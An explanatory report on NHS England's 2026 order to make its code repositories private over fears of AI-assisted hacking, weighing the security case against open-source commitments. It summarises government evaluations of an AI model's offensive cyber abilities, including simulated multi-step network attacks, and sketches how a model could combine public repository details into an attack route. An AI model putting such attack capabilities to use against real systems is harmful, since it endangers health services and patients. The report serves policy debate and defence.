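# NHS England's closure of its open-source repositories over AI hacking fears

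## Public code in the NHS and the AI model that changed the argument

On 29 April 2026 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, told its technology teams to stop publishing most of their code. According to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026), all its code repositories had to be private from 11 May unless its Engineering Board formally approved an exception. NHS England said the restriction was temporary and gave as its reason the rapid progress of AI models that can take in and reason about large amounts of code, citing Anthropic's Mythos as an example.

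Open source campaigners objected that the order went back on earlier commitments. Some cyber security experts supported it. Saif Abed, founding partner of the consultancy The AbedGraham Group, told Digital Health News that it was "a sensible temporary step". In May the Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets digital standards for UK government, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* and told public bodies to keep their code open by default. NHS England had responded to the same risk with the opposite rule. The dispute is about whether hiding the code makes NHS systems safer, and whether any gain is worth what the health service and everyone else lose by it.

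### What a public repository is

Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write and other software turns into a website or app. The NHS service manual, for example, is a website of standards and guidance for people who build digital services for the health service. Its source code is a set of text files that determine what each page contains and how it looks. Programmers keep these files in a repository, which stores a project's code and documents along with the history of every change. Keeping that history is called version control.

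GitHub is a website where NHS teams, like much of the software industry, host repositories. The service manual's team uses it to work with people outside the NHS, and states in *Make new source code open*, a page of the manual, that all the information it keeps there is open to the public. If the team made its repository private, so that only chosen people could read it, the manual would stay online and look the same, but outsiders could no longer read the underlying text, see when and why a page changed, or propose a correction.

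Copyright covers code, so publishing it doesn't by itself give others permission to use it. A public body that wants others to build on its work has to attach a licence. Open source code has a licence that lets anyone read, reuse and change it. GDS uses the MIT licence, which it gives as an example in *Making source code open and reusable*. The licence is a few short paragraphs long and requires little more than that users keep the copyright notice. With closed source software, only the supplier can see how the program works.

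Nobody can alter a running service just by reading its code, and patients' records are not in the repository. "How the code is built is public, but the data is private," a critic of NHS England explained in Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025). A program reaches its data using secrets such as passwords, keys and access tokens. GDS forbids teams to put these in source code and requires them to use a separate system that supplies them to the program. This prevents unauthorised staff from reading the keys and lets a team change a key without rewriting the program. A stranger who studies a well-kept public repository can therefore learn how the service works but will not find the keys needed to access it.

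But the stranger may find a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the software or its set-up that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw, and remediation means fixing it or otherwise removing the danger. The flaw exists whether or not outsiders can read the code, and the main technical disagreement is about how much reading the code helps them find it.

### What the NHS repositories hold

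NHS repositories differ widely in how useful they could be to an attacker. Some contain only documentation, such as the text of guidance. Others hold design components, which are the buttons, forms and page layouts that teams copy so that NHS websites look and behave alike. Most of the content in both kinds is public anyway because it appears on the websites.

Data standards set a common format for the information that one system passes to another. They only work if outsiders read them, because a company that sells software to hospitals has to know the format before it can write anything that connects. GDS describes open standards in *Make use of open standards* as common rules, designed collaboratively and publicly available, that let anyone create compatible products.

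Much of the rest is statistical code. NHS-R Community's *Open code in the NHS*, a directory of open health service analysis, includes an example report on accident and emergency attendances and a large collection of material on reproducible analytical pipelines. These programs carry out every step from raw data to published figure, so another analyst can rerun them and check the result. The code is published without the private records it processes.

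The remaining kind of public code runs live services, where the security concern is strongest. During the pandemic the NHS published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, which ran on millions of phones. An attacker can reach a flaw in software like this, which is hardly true of a flaw in a style guide. A rule for "all repositories" covers live services and style guides alike.

### NHS England and its planned abolition

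NHS England is responsible only for England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services, and the order of April 2026 did not apply to them. NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other local services, are separate organisations from NHS England, and some publish their own code. NHS-R Community's directory mentions a team at Nottinghamshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust that did so. But NHS England owns most of the code at issue because it absorbed NHSX and NHS Digital, the two national bodies that used to lead on health technology.

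NHS England may not own the code for much longer. On 13 March 2025 the government announced that it would close the organisation and hand its work to the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC). The target is March 2027, subject to Parliament's approval, according to DHSC's *Health Bill equality impact assessments summary*. The Health Bill, which would abolish NHS England, would also transfer its data and digital functions to the Secretary of State, according to DHSC's *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet from May. The bill also allows for transfer schemes to move NHS England's property, rights and liabilities to the department and other bodies, as a minister explained in the committee debate available as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 1*. Copyright in code is a form of property, so the code would presumably move as well.

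None of this is law yet. The bill went from the Commons to the House of Lords in September 2026. UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) shows that it was still there in late November, with the latest list of committee-stage amendments dated 24 November. For now NHS England controls its repositories, but a government department may well end up deciding whether to reopen them.

### The openness rules in force in April 2026

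NHS England's order went against the open-by-default policy that the government had held for about ten years. Under that policy, public bodies publish code paid for with public money unless they have a specific reason not to. Under private by default, code stays hidden unless someone specially approves its publication.

The most demanding version of the policy is in the government Service Standard, a list of 14 points that government digital services must meet. Under point 12, *Make new source code open*, teams must make all new source code open and reusable and publish it under appropriate licences. A team that cannot do this for "specific subsets of the source code" must provide "a convincing explanation". The NHS service standard has a similar point 12, last updated in December 2019. Under it, NHS teams should write code in the open from the start, leave out secrets, keep ownership of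 what they create and offer it for reuse under an open licence.

Point 3 of *The Technology Code of Practice*, the agreed standard for technology projects across government, is looser. It asks teams to publish their code and use open source software for the sake of "transparency, flexibility and accountability". The Department for Work and Pensions' *Open-Source Code Publishing Policy*, updated on 2 February 2026, repeats both government rules in these words, so the wording was current less than three months before the NHS order.

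These rules are less strict than they may seem, and none of them is an Act of Parliament. GDS wants teams to use the Code of Practice for every project, but to "follow as many points as are practical". In an edition of the Code that GDS adapted for readers abroad, a plan meets point 3 if it shows that the team has considered publishing its code. The UK text of the neighbouring point on open standards sets a similar test. A body that considered openness and decided against it could plausibly say that it had complied with the Code. The Service Standard is stricter because the explanation for keeping code closed has to fit particular pieces of code, which is hard to reconcile with a general closure that allows exceptions on application.

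The reasons behind the rules are mostly about money. The public has already paid for the code, so others should be able to build on it. Reuse also saves departments from paying for the same work twice. When only one company has the code, only that company can change the service. An open licence weakens that hold by letting a rival take over the code. GDS adds that outsiders spot bugs and suggest features, and that teams working in the open from the first day deal with sensitive material as they go, which avoids a long and costly check at the end.

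The exceptions to publishing government code were already in place in 2026, and they were narrow. The Cabinet Office's *How to store source code* lists the usual ones: keys and credentials, algorithms that detect fraud, and code or data that would reveal a policy before ministers announce it. The policy exception is temporary, since GDS requires teams to open the code as soon as possible after the announcement. Publishing a fraud-detection algorithm does damage even if the code has no flaw, because anyone who can read the test that flags a suspicious claim can write a claim that passes it.

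Security in general was a weaker reason for closure. GDS accepted in *Making source code open and reusable* that teams might keep some code closed for security reasons, but it also told them that code with a security function need not be secret. It gave cryptography as an example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology chose its SHA-3 algorithm, which produces a digital fingerprint of a file, through an open competition and standardisation process that took nine years. Experts could attack every candidate in public, and users of cryptographic methods need to keep only their keys secret.

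GDS did warn that a team which publishes the exact versions of the software in its service makes it easier for attackers to spot what is out of date. It advised teams to plan for updates whether their code was open or closed. Teams that found a flaw in published code could prepare the fix in a private copy and release it when it was ready. GDS last updated this guidance in October 2017, so officials knew long before 2026 that public code gives attackers some help. NHSX (2019) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security authority, had assessed the risks of coding in the open and did not consider them significant.

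NHS England had begun to move away from this position before Mythos appeared. In December 2025 it removed the open source policy pages from its websites, though the government standards and the NHS service standard stayed in place. It described the removal as part of a regular clean-up, but one anonymous source working with the organisation told Digital Health News that NHS England had security concerns and doubted it had the capacity to maintain open source software. If the source is right, AI strengthened a reluctance that already existed.

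### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The 2017 and 2019 assessments were based on the assumption that a person would have to read the code. A thorough security review of unfamiliar code takes a specialist days or weeks, and few attackers would spend that long on an obscure NHS repository. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, put that assumption in doubt. Anthropic said the model, part of its general-purpose Claude family, could outperform humans at some hacking and cyber security tasks. A user can give such a model a whole repository and ask it to look for vulnerabilities. With the right tools, the model can also test whether a suspected flaw is real and draft an exploit for it. Examining another repository then costs only the computer time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published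 its evaluation of the model's cyber skills on 13 April, sixteen days before the NHS order.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it through a programme called Project Glasswing to find software flaws so that they could be repaired. An attacker would search for flaws in much the same way, so early access gives defenders a head start until attackers have something comparable. In April 2026, then, the danger to NHS code came less from Mythos Preview, which an ordinary criminal could not simply buy, than from the models that would follow it.

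In November 2026, Anthropic released a stronger model than Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5.2, and a generally available version of it, Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Arguments for closing or opening NHS code are therefore out of date if they depend on Mythos Preview's particular abilities or on who had access to it that spring.

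## What NHS England ordered and what has been withdrawn

### The missing policy pages

The first public sign of a change was the removal of NHS England's open source policy pages in December 2025. Marcus Baw, a freelance software developer and clinical informatician, noticed that the pages' addresses led to error messages. He complained that there had been "no explanation, consultation or replacement". Digital Health News reported the removal on 22 December.

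NHS England's spokesperson said the clean-up had removed the pages because the policies no longer existed. They had lapsed in 2021, when NHSX merged into NHS Digital and NHS England. The spokesperson added that NHS England followed the government's service standards, which covered open source, so by this account nothing had changed for the teams writing code.

The anonymous source who spoke of security worries and too little capacity gave a different reason, but the two accounts are compatible. The pages may well have been out of date, but they had been for about four years, so the merger doesn't explain why someone took them down in late 2025. No published document backs the source's account. The part about security is more believable because NHS England gave security as its reason in SDLC-8, the guidance note it sent to staff four months later. NHS England has not said publicly that it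 lacks the capacity to maintain open source software.

### The text of SDLC-8

NHS England issued a note called SDLC-8 on 29 April 2026 (SDLC usually stands for "software development life cycle"). Terence Eden published what appears to be the full text in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026). Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, helped write the policies that the note overrode.

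The note required repositories to be private by default. A team could make one "internal" if colleagues elsewhere in the enterprise had a legitimate need to see it. On GitHub, every member of the organisation's enterprise account can read an internal repository, so NHS England teams could still share code with each other, but a software supplier or hospital trust outside that account presumably could not see it. The Engineering Board could approve public access only for "an explicit and exceptional need".

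NHS England said it wanted to stop public repositories from revealing more than their teams intended. It said attackers might exploit source code, architectural decisions, configuration detail and "contextual information", and that advances in AI had increased the risk. It called the rule a "red line" that would keep code closed by default while it assessed the effect of those advances.

Teams that wanted an exemption had to declare it to an engineering mailbox by the end of Wednesday 6 May, a week after the note went out and with a bank holiday in between. NHS England would switch what it called "P&P Public repositories" to private on Monday 11 May, though teams could do so sooner. A central spreadsheet tracked the public repositories. The text Eden published includes no test for what counts as exceptional and no review date.

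NHS England didn't explain "P&P" in the note, but it is probably the name of an internal division. If so, the switch on 11 May applied only to that division's repositories, although the private-by-default rule applied to everyone. Press reports generally treated 11 May as the deadline for all of NHS England's code. The narrower reading would help explain why so much of the code was still public after that date.

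### How the order became public

The text is public because people inside the health service leaked it. Eden wrote that several people had told him the same story. A few days before he published the note, someone also sent him a remark attributed to an unnamed senior technical person at NHS England, who said most repositories would go "unless they're essential" and that this would last "until we're on top of that risk". The remark is second-hand, but SDLC-8 largely matched it.

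New Scientist also obtained the guidance and reported it on 1 May, in an article that the blogger Dan reposted as *NHS England rushes to hide software over AI hacking fears*. The Register's *NHS to close-source hundreds of GitHub repos over AI, security concerns* followed on 5 May, and Digital Health News also saw a copy. There is little reason to doubt Eden's text, because the passages these outlets quoted match it almost word for word and NHS England, as far as their reports show, did not dispute the guidance when it answered reporters' questions.

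NHS England told Digital Health News and The Register, in the same two-sentence statement, that it was "temporarily restricting access to some NHS England source code" to strengthen cyber security while it assessed the impact of AI, and that it would continue to publish code "where there is a clear need". The statement is milder than the note to staff, which covered all repositories rather than "some" source code and required staff to show an "exceptional" need rather than a "clear" one. Either NHS England expected to approve a fair number of exceptions or its press office softened the order.

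The restriction was meant to be temporary and to last as long as the assessment. The Register reported that NHS England gave no estimate of when either would end and did not answer questions about which AI threats to its repositories worried it most.

### Whether a warning about Mythos prompted the order

NHS England mentioned Mythos in SDLC-8 only as an example of what AI models could now do. The most specific account of what prompted the order came from the trade journal HSJ (2026) on 6 May. Without naming its sources, HSJ said it "understands" that NHS England acted after researchers with access to Mythos warned it that the model could find and expose vulnerabilities in open source software used across the NHS.

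One of the researchers, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, spoke on the record. He is executive director of the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit that works to protect open source technology. According to HSJ, the lab had advance access to Mythos and found vulnerabilities in open source NHS software, and Harbuz then alerted NHS England. He said the flaws were "not unique to the NHS" but that exploiting them could seriously affect services the public uses. He also said that restricting access to the code "will not improve security".

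A named participant therefore says that NHS England received a warning, but only HSJ's unnamed sources say that the warning caused the order. HSJ was also unclear about whose software had the flaws, referring in one place to "commonly used software" and in another to open source NHS software. If the flaws were in components that the NHS shares with thousands of other organisations, those components would stay public even if NHS England closed its own repositories.

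Later writers were more definite but had no new evidence. In mid-May Eden (2026) wrote in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* that it "looks to me" as if a small group in NHS England had received a report of potential vulnerabilities found by Mythos. On 17 May the software developer Simon Willison (2026) linked to Eden's post and wrote that NHS England was responding to vulnerabilities reported as part of Project Glasswing, which Eden had not mentioned. By September Kimmich and John (2026) were stating the link to Glasswing as fact in *Open by Default After AI*, a policy brief with recommendations from the industry body OpenUK.

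The link is plausible, given the lab's advance access to Mythos, but NHS England has not confirmed it. Its statement in May referred only to "rapid developments in AI models". Harbuz's warning most likely prompted the order or at least sped it up.

### How many repositories have gone

Counts of the withdrawn repositories vary widely, partly because people disagree about how many existed. NHS England keeps its code in several GitHub organisations, which are shared accounts that each hold many repositories. Some came from bodies it absorbed. NHS England's *Open Source Healthcare Statistics*, with data from June 2025, listed 445 public repositories for NHS Digital, 200 for NHS Connect and 157 for NHS England itself, a total of 802. A directory page titled *NHS England* covered nine GitHub organisations and listed 1,287 repositories at the end of May 2026. It counted only 371 as active, so most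 were presumably old or finished. Eden's figure of "thousands" of NHS repositories must include code from other parts of the health service.

In mid-May, within a week of the deadline, Eden said that "nearly 200" repositories had been closed and warned that more might follow. He could identify specific closures because a friend had copied the repositories beforehand. Kimmich and John said that closure was only partial as of 17 May, with nearly 200 to over 850 repositories closed, "depending on the source". Their lower figure matches Eden's, but they did not say where the higher one came from.

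The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that campaigns for publicly funded software to be free for anyone to use and change, published the next count on 23 November. Näder (2026) reported in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that at least 152 repositories had disappeared since the beginning of September from four "NHS-related organisations", presumably GitHub organisations. About a third of their repositories had disappeared since May.

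Eden's count and the FSFE's are reasonably consistent. Nearly 200 closures by mid-May and another 152 from September onwards make about 350. If that is a third of the total, the four organisations started with roughly 1,050 public repositories, which is between the 802 in NHS England's own statistics and the 1,287 in the directory. This rough check assumes that both counts covered much the same organisations and that few repositories closed between June and August, but about 350 is the best available estimate of how many had closed by late November.

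The figure of 850 does not fit. It is larger than the entire 2025 total for the three organisations. If 850 repositories had closed by mid-May and that was a third of the total or less, the four organisations would have started with more than 2,500. The figure may include every repository the order covered, not just those already closed. NHS England may instead have closed far more in May and then reopened many, but none of the reports mentions a large reopening.

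The FSFE's figures also show that about two thirds of the repositories were still public in November, and that a large share of the withdrawals came in the autumn, months after the 11 May deadline. Perhaps the Engineering Board approved many exceptions, or teams were slow to comply. Outsiders can't tell, because NHS England gave no number for exceptions in its May statement.

Näder reported no sign of a reversal by late November, and NHS England had still not announced an end date. Eden's freedom of information request for the internal discussions was pending in September.

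### How outsiders count missing repositories

The FSFE took its figure of 152 from uk-gov-mirror, a GitHub project that keeps a report of deleted repositories. A mirror is an automatically updated copy of someone else's repositories. The program that updates it typically fetches the list of an organisation's public repositories from GitHub, copies each one, and repeats this at intervals. If a repository has disappeared from the list since the last check, the program can log it as gone.

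People were making such copies for reasons unrelated to SDLC-8. A separate collection of NHSX code, *nhsx mirror*, includes a tool for copying GitHub organisations that "occasionally take down repositories". Some removals are routine, and a count of all repositories removed since May will include them.

A mirror can't show why a repository disappeared, because GitHub gives outsiders the same "not found" page whether the owner has deleted the repository or made it private. When a team renames a repository or moves it to another organisation, GitHub normally forwards visitors to the new address, but the old name drops off the list. A program that only compares names will therefore record a loss.

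Archived repositories are also easy to mistake for withdrawn ones. Nobody can change an archived repository on GitHub, but anyone can still read it, so a careful count of withdrawals would leave it out. The directory of NHS England's code also lists a separate organisation for old projects, nhsuk-archive. A repository that a team moved there would disappear from its original list but remain public.

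All of these inflate the count of withdrawals, but other gaps reduce it. Projects that teams have started in private since April never appeared on a public list, so a mirror can't show that they are missing. A mirror also leaves out repositories that closed before its first copy and those in organisations it doesn't follow. Näder worded the finding carefully, saying that "at least" 152 repositories were no longer at "their previous public locations". The finding doesn't show that SDLC-8 caused every disappearance, but routine tidying is unlikely to explain the loss of a third of the repositories in six months, straight after an order to close them.

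### The kinds of code affected

NHS sources told The Register that very few of the repositories that were public before the order held anything remotely sensitive. Their examples of the contents were documentation, architecture diagrams and internal tools such as web apps for managing clinic times. Eden described most of the code similarly, adding data sets, research tools and web page designs. NHS England evidently disagreed about some of this material, since SDLC-8 lists architectural decisions among the things an attacker might exploit.

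According to Näder, the withdrawn repositories include code and documentation for primary care services (mainly GP practices), vaccinations and screening. Others hold standards for exchanging data between systems or analytical code that the NHS uses to produce health statistics, so the withdrawals reach well beyond software that runs live services.

At the end of May, the *NHS England* directory still listed as public much of the code that other developers build on, including the page components for NHS websites, the service manual and the specifications that outside programmers need to connect to NHS systems. The directory was a stored copy and may have been some days behind GitHub.

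## NHS England's case for closing the code

NHS England has explained the closure of its code only in a few lines of its 29 April staff note (SDLC-8) and in a two-sentence press statement. The case is that AI models can now read whole collections of code and draw conclusions from them, and that attackers can learn much more from public repositories than the code itself. NHS England has too many repositories to check quickly. Teams can reverse a closure later, unlike a cyber attack that stops hospitals from treating patients.

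Only the points about AI and about what repositories reveal come from SDLC-8. The rest is reasoning needed for a general but temporary closure to make sense, and people outside NHS England support some of it.

### What a model could piece together

NHS England was concerned about models capable of "large-scale code ingestion, inference, and reasoning", according to a note quoted by Digital Health News. Ingestion means reading in a lot of code at once. Inference means working out things that no file states, which is more worrying. Besides the code itself, the note listed architectural decisions, configuration detail and context. Architectural decisions settle how a service splits into parts and which parts trust each other. Configuration covers settings such as how long a login lasts. Context could be almost anything else in a repository, such as a programmer's comment or an old discussion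 of a bug.

Details in separate repositories may be harmless alone but revealing in combination. Suppose one team publishes a diagram showing that a booking website passes requests to an index of patients. Another team's files show which version of a login component several services share. In another repository, a programmer has noted that a check will stay off until a supplier fixes its side. An attacker who combines these details has a route from a public website towards patient data and a good idea of where to attack. But a reviewer who looked at each repository separately would probably have approved them all.

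People could always piece together information from separate repositories, but few would have read hundreds of them in the hope of finding a connection, whereas an AI model can. This is the best argument for a general rule. If that is the danger, asking each team to remove its own sensitive files won't be enough, because no team can see what its files reveal when combined with everyone else's.

NHS England gave no example of a model doing this with its repositories. The premise is reasonable, though. Even GDS, which rejects general closure, accepts in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* that source code can reduce an attacker's uncertainty, and that AI may increase that advantage. GDS also assumes that teams keep internal network addresses and administrators' entry points out of public code. But teams make mistakes. In November, Kobie (2026) reported in *Researchers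 ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* that public government code contained working credentials. Nobody has measured how much an attacker gains from combining the harmless pieces.

### Too many repositories to check

Checking the code before deciding what to hide would have been slow. Five people each reviewing one repository a day would need 200 working days to get through the roughly 1,000 public repositories, and many would have changed by then. Closing first and reviewing afterwards nominally took twelve days. Eden, who opposed the closure, also wrote that the work of assessing all the NHS repositories and then closing them would be "massive".

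The same engineers also had to prepare for urgent software updates. In NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), Ollie Whitehouse warned that skilled people with AI could exploit technical debt "at scale and at pace". Technical debt is the backlog of problems that builds up when an organisation puts short-term gains ahead of sound products. He told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches, which are software updates that fix flaws. A team that has to install many urgent patches has less time to read through old repositories.

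If the anonymous source who spoke to Digital Health News was right about NHS England's lack of capacity, there is reason to doubt that a short closure would be enough. If NHS England lacks the people to review its code in May, it will still lack them in November unless it hires some or automates the work. AI tools created the problem, but they can also do part of the reviewing, which makes the backlog less daunting than the sum above suggests.

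### What AISI had found by mid-April

The best public evidence about Mythos Preview when NHS England issued its order was AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published on 13 April. One of AISI's two kinds of test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

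A real attack chains many such steps together, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview's results kept improving up to that limit, and AISI expected them to improve further with a higher one.

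The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and it lacked security tools that real companies often have. The model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation built around the technology that controls physical equipment. AISI drew no strong conclusion from that failure because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections.

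AI cyber capabilities were also advancing quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. An organisation that waited for firm proof of danger could expect the proof to be out of date when it arrived. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated networks, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

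Some doubted that Mythos was so special. The Register noted that Anthropic hadn't said how often the model raised false alarms, and that in some tests freely available models came closer to it than Anthropic implied. This doesn't weaken NHS England's case, because attackers had less reason to wait for Mythos if other models were nearly as good. The Register also cited analysts at the research firm Forrester, who warned that open source software would face a genuine threat once powerful models reached the public.

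AISI's results gave NHS England good reason to think that AI had become dangerous to poorly protected organisations, but little evidence about public code. AISI reported no comparison between attacks with the source code and attacks without it. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. As Eden pointed out, neither AISI nor the NCSC had recommended closing repositories.

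### The attack on Synnovis

Health services have good reason to fear cyber attacks. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that tests blood and other samples for the NHS and is partly owned by two London hospital trusts. They used ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that it cannot use them. The attack delayed more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and planned procedures, and Synnovis did not fully restore its services until December, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). The criminals also published stolen data, and Synnovis took more than a year to work out which organisations' data had been taken.

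One patient died unexpectedly during the disruption. King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust investigated and found that several factors contributed, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) called it the first known case in which health officials had publicly confirmed that a cyber attack caused or contributed to a death. The count of other injuries rose. In November 2024 the local NHS board recorded five cases of moderate harm and none of serious harm. Two months later, NHS data obtained by Bloomberg News showed two cases of severe harm and 11 of moderate harm, as reported in Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025).

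Public source code played no known part in the attack. Beverley Bryant, then joint chief digital information officer of the two trusts, blamed the lack of two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. She said in Digital Health News' *‘Two-factor authentication may have stopped Synnovis cyber attack’* (2024) that the attack "may not have happened" with it. Shabad (2026) wrote in *Why the NHS cybersecurity culture cannot be audited into existence* that two-factor authentication would have prevented the attack. Neither account mentions source code, and hiding NHS England's repositories would not have strengthened a supplier's logins.

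So Synnovis shows how much harm an attack can do, but not that closing code prevents one. A precautionary argument can still work with a small effect if the harm is large enough. If closure lowered the yearly chance of another attack on this scale by one percentage point, it would prevent about 110 delayed appointments a year on average, besides injuries, and many people would accept some inconvenience to programmers for that. If the reduction were nearer to a thousandth of a percentage point, the benefit would be negligible. NHS England has published no estimate of the reduction, and the severity of the harm can't substitute for one, because it would equally justify any measure that someone thought might help.

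Saif Abed, the consultant who called the closure "a sensible temporary step", had called for a public inquiry into the Synnovis attack six months before the order. He said in Digital Health News' *Cyber security expert calls for public inquiry into Synnovis attack* (2025) that the NHS had no standard way of measuring harm to patients from cyber attacks, and that attributing only one death to the Synnovis attack was "a total underestimate". Someone who believes the NHS undercounts such harm is likely to want it to act before the evidence is complete.

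### The assessment that NHS England has not published

Abed, who supported the closure, told Digital Health News that he expected NHS England to follow it with "a transparent and published assessment of the threat" from systems such as Mythos, and with a funded strategy for dealing with that threat. In September Kimmich and John wrote that NHS England had published no threat model, meaning a statement of who might attack, what they would gain from public code and how that would lead to harm. Neither SDLC-8 nor the press statement included a review date or criteria for reopening the code.

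NHS England had a respectable reason to say little in the early days. If it had explained exactly what worried it before anyone had fixed the flaws, it would have told attackers where to look. Mike Fell, who runs its national cyber security operations, told a conference in October 2025 that "ill-judged transparency can make things worse" at certain stages of an incident, when much is still unclear. He was talking about attacks in progress, but the situation in late April may have felt similar. HSJ's *NHSE locks down ‘open source’ code over Mythos AI fears* (2026) described the vulnerabilities that researchers had found with Mythos as "pretty severe".

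That justifies leaving out details, but a threat model doesn't need them. NHS England could have written that a ransomware gang might use AI to study the public code of a booking service, find a way past the login sooner, and shut the service down. Attackers would have learned nothing from that sentence or from a review date. Fell also said that organisations should share information after an incident so that others can learn from it, and six months is a long time for the early stage of an incident to last.

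### Whether the closure is still temporary

NHS England and the people speaking for it have described the end of the closure in different ways. The press statement tied it to an assessment of AI's impact, which a competent team could finish in weeks or months. The unnamed senior technologist whose remark reached Eden spoke of getting "on top of that risk", which could take years. In SDLC-8, NHS England gave a further purpose, to ensure that any publication of code was "a deliberate, reviewed, and justified decision", which describes a permanent approval process. A team reading the note could reasonably conclude that it would still need approval to publish code after the assessment ended.

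Näder still saw no sign of a reversal in late November. NHS England could reply that the danger has grown since April because newer models are better at attacking systems. Having closed its code because of Mythos Preview, it would look foolish if it reopened everything just as stronger models arrived. This is a fair answer to anyone who expected the code back by summer, but it makes the closure permanent in practice, because models will keep getting stronger.

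The closure is easier to defend as a head start. For a few months only selected organisations had Mythos Preview, and NHS England could have used that time to find and fix the worst flaws in its code while fewer people could read it. Government guidance already let teams prepare a fix in private before releasing it, and the closure would have applied the same idea on a much larger scale. But the head start was always going to be short. Kimmich and John argue that a closure based on what one model can do has "a shelf life measured in a single release cycle", since similar abilities reach freely downloadable models within months. NHS England has not said whether it used the time to fix flaws.

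The autumn withdrawals also count against this defence. NHS England gave its teams a week to apply for exemptions, presumably because it thought the danger was urgent, yet at least 152 of the repositories it eventually hid stayed public until September or later. Whatever the reason for the delay, NHS England accepted months of exposure for that code.

Reopening the repositories also takes more than changing a setting on GitHub. GDS warns that closure can become a "one-way door", because teams stop keeping private code fit for strangers to read, and the work needed to publish it safely grows the longer it stays closed.

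### Why documentation and design files

The combination argument justifies hiding some documentation. An architecture diagram shows how systems connect, which an attacker would otherwise have to work out, and it may be more useful to them than thousands of lines of code. The argument is much weaker for the buttons and page layouts that NHS websites share, because anyone with a browser can already inspect them. It is weaker still for data standards, which are meant for outsiders to read.

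NHS England's best defence of a rule that covers every repository is probably that labels are unreliable. A repository that a team calls documentation may contain a configuration file, or a password that someone deleted years ago but that remains in its change history. Closing everything avoids the risk of leaving the wrong thing public while someone checks. That seems sensible for the first few weeks. But automated scanners can search a repository and its history for passwords, and a person can tell a style guide from a booking service in a few minutes.

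NHS England seems to have made such distinctions at first, since the service manual and the shared page components were still public at the end of May. But by November it had also withdrawn data standards. To justify that, it would need to explain how an attacker could harm patients by reading a format that its suppliers already have.

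## The critics' case for keeping the code open

NHS England's critics argue that secrecy is a poor way to protect a system and that fewer people look for flaws in hidden code. They also say that the public should have the code because it paid for it, an argument that would hold even if closure made the NHS a little safer.

### Who the critics are

Terence Eden is the most prominent critic. He worked for NHSX, GDS and i.AI, the government's in-house AI team, and briefed ministers on open source. He also has a personal stake in policies he helped draft, and wrote in May that he was "bitter and angry" to see the work undone.

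The FSFE would probably have opposed the closure whatever the reason, given what it campaigns for. In its statement of 4 May 2026, *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors*, it asked NHS England to reverse any blanket policy and publish SDLC-8.

Sal Kimmich and Simon John published their September brief on the website of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Kimmich co-chairs one of the foundation's working groups and is policy manager at OpenUK. John manages security certification at TuxCare, which sells security updates for Linux systems. Both work for organisations with an interest in open source.

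Vlad-Stefan Harbuz told HSJ that closure would not improve security. His non-profit also exists to protect open source technology, but his view is harder to dismiss than those of the other critics because he had seen the flaws his non-profit found with Mythos, while they were arguing from general experience.

Some clinicians and health software developers also favour open code. Marcus Baw, a clinical informatician and developer, argued for it in December 2025, four months before the order.

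Kimmich and John blame the closure on "non-technical" managers who heard a lot about what AI can do for attackers and too little about what it can do for defenders. There is little evidence for this. The remark that reached Eden before the order supposedly came from a senior technical person, and NHS England had its Engineering Board decide on exceptions. Its engineers may have judged the risk badly, but the critics can't assume that no engineer was involved.

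An open letter to NHS England states, "Code paid for with public money should be open to the public" (quoted in *Open letter urges NHS England to uphold open source commitments*, posted by tvararu). This doesn't answer NHS England's security concern, because someone could accept the principle and still think that the public would rather have a safer hospital than a booking system whose code they can read. The critics therefore also need their security arguments.

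### Security through obscurity

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works instead of making it safe even if they do. Johannes Näder of the FSFE said it "has been debunked as a security measure for a long time".

The objection goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born language teacher in Paris. His 1883 article "La cryptographie militaire" set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use by telegraph. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, a word or number that sender and receiver agree on, had to stay secret, and they had to be able to change it whenever they liked.

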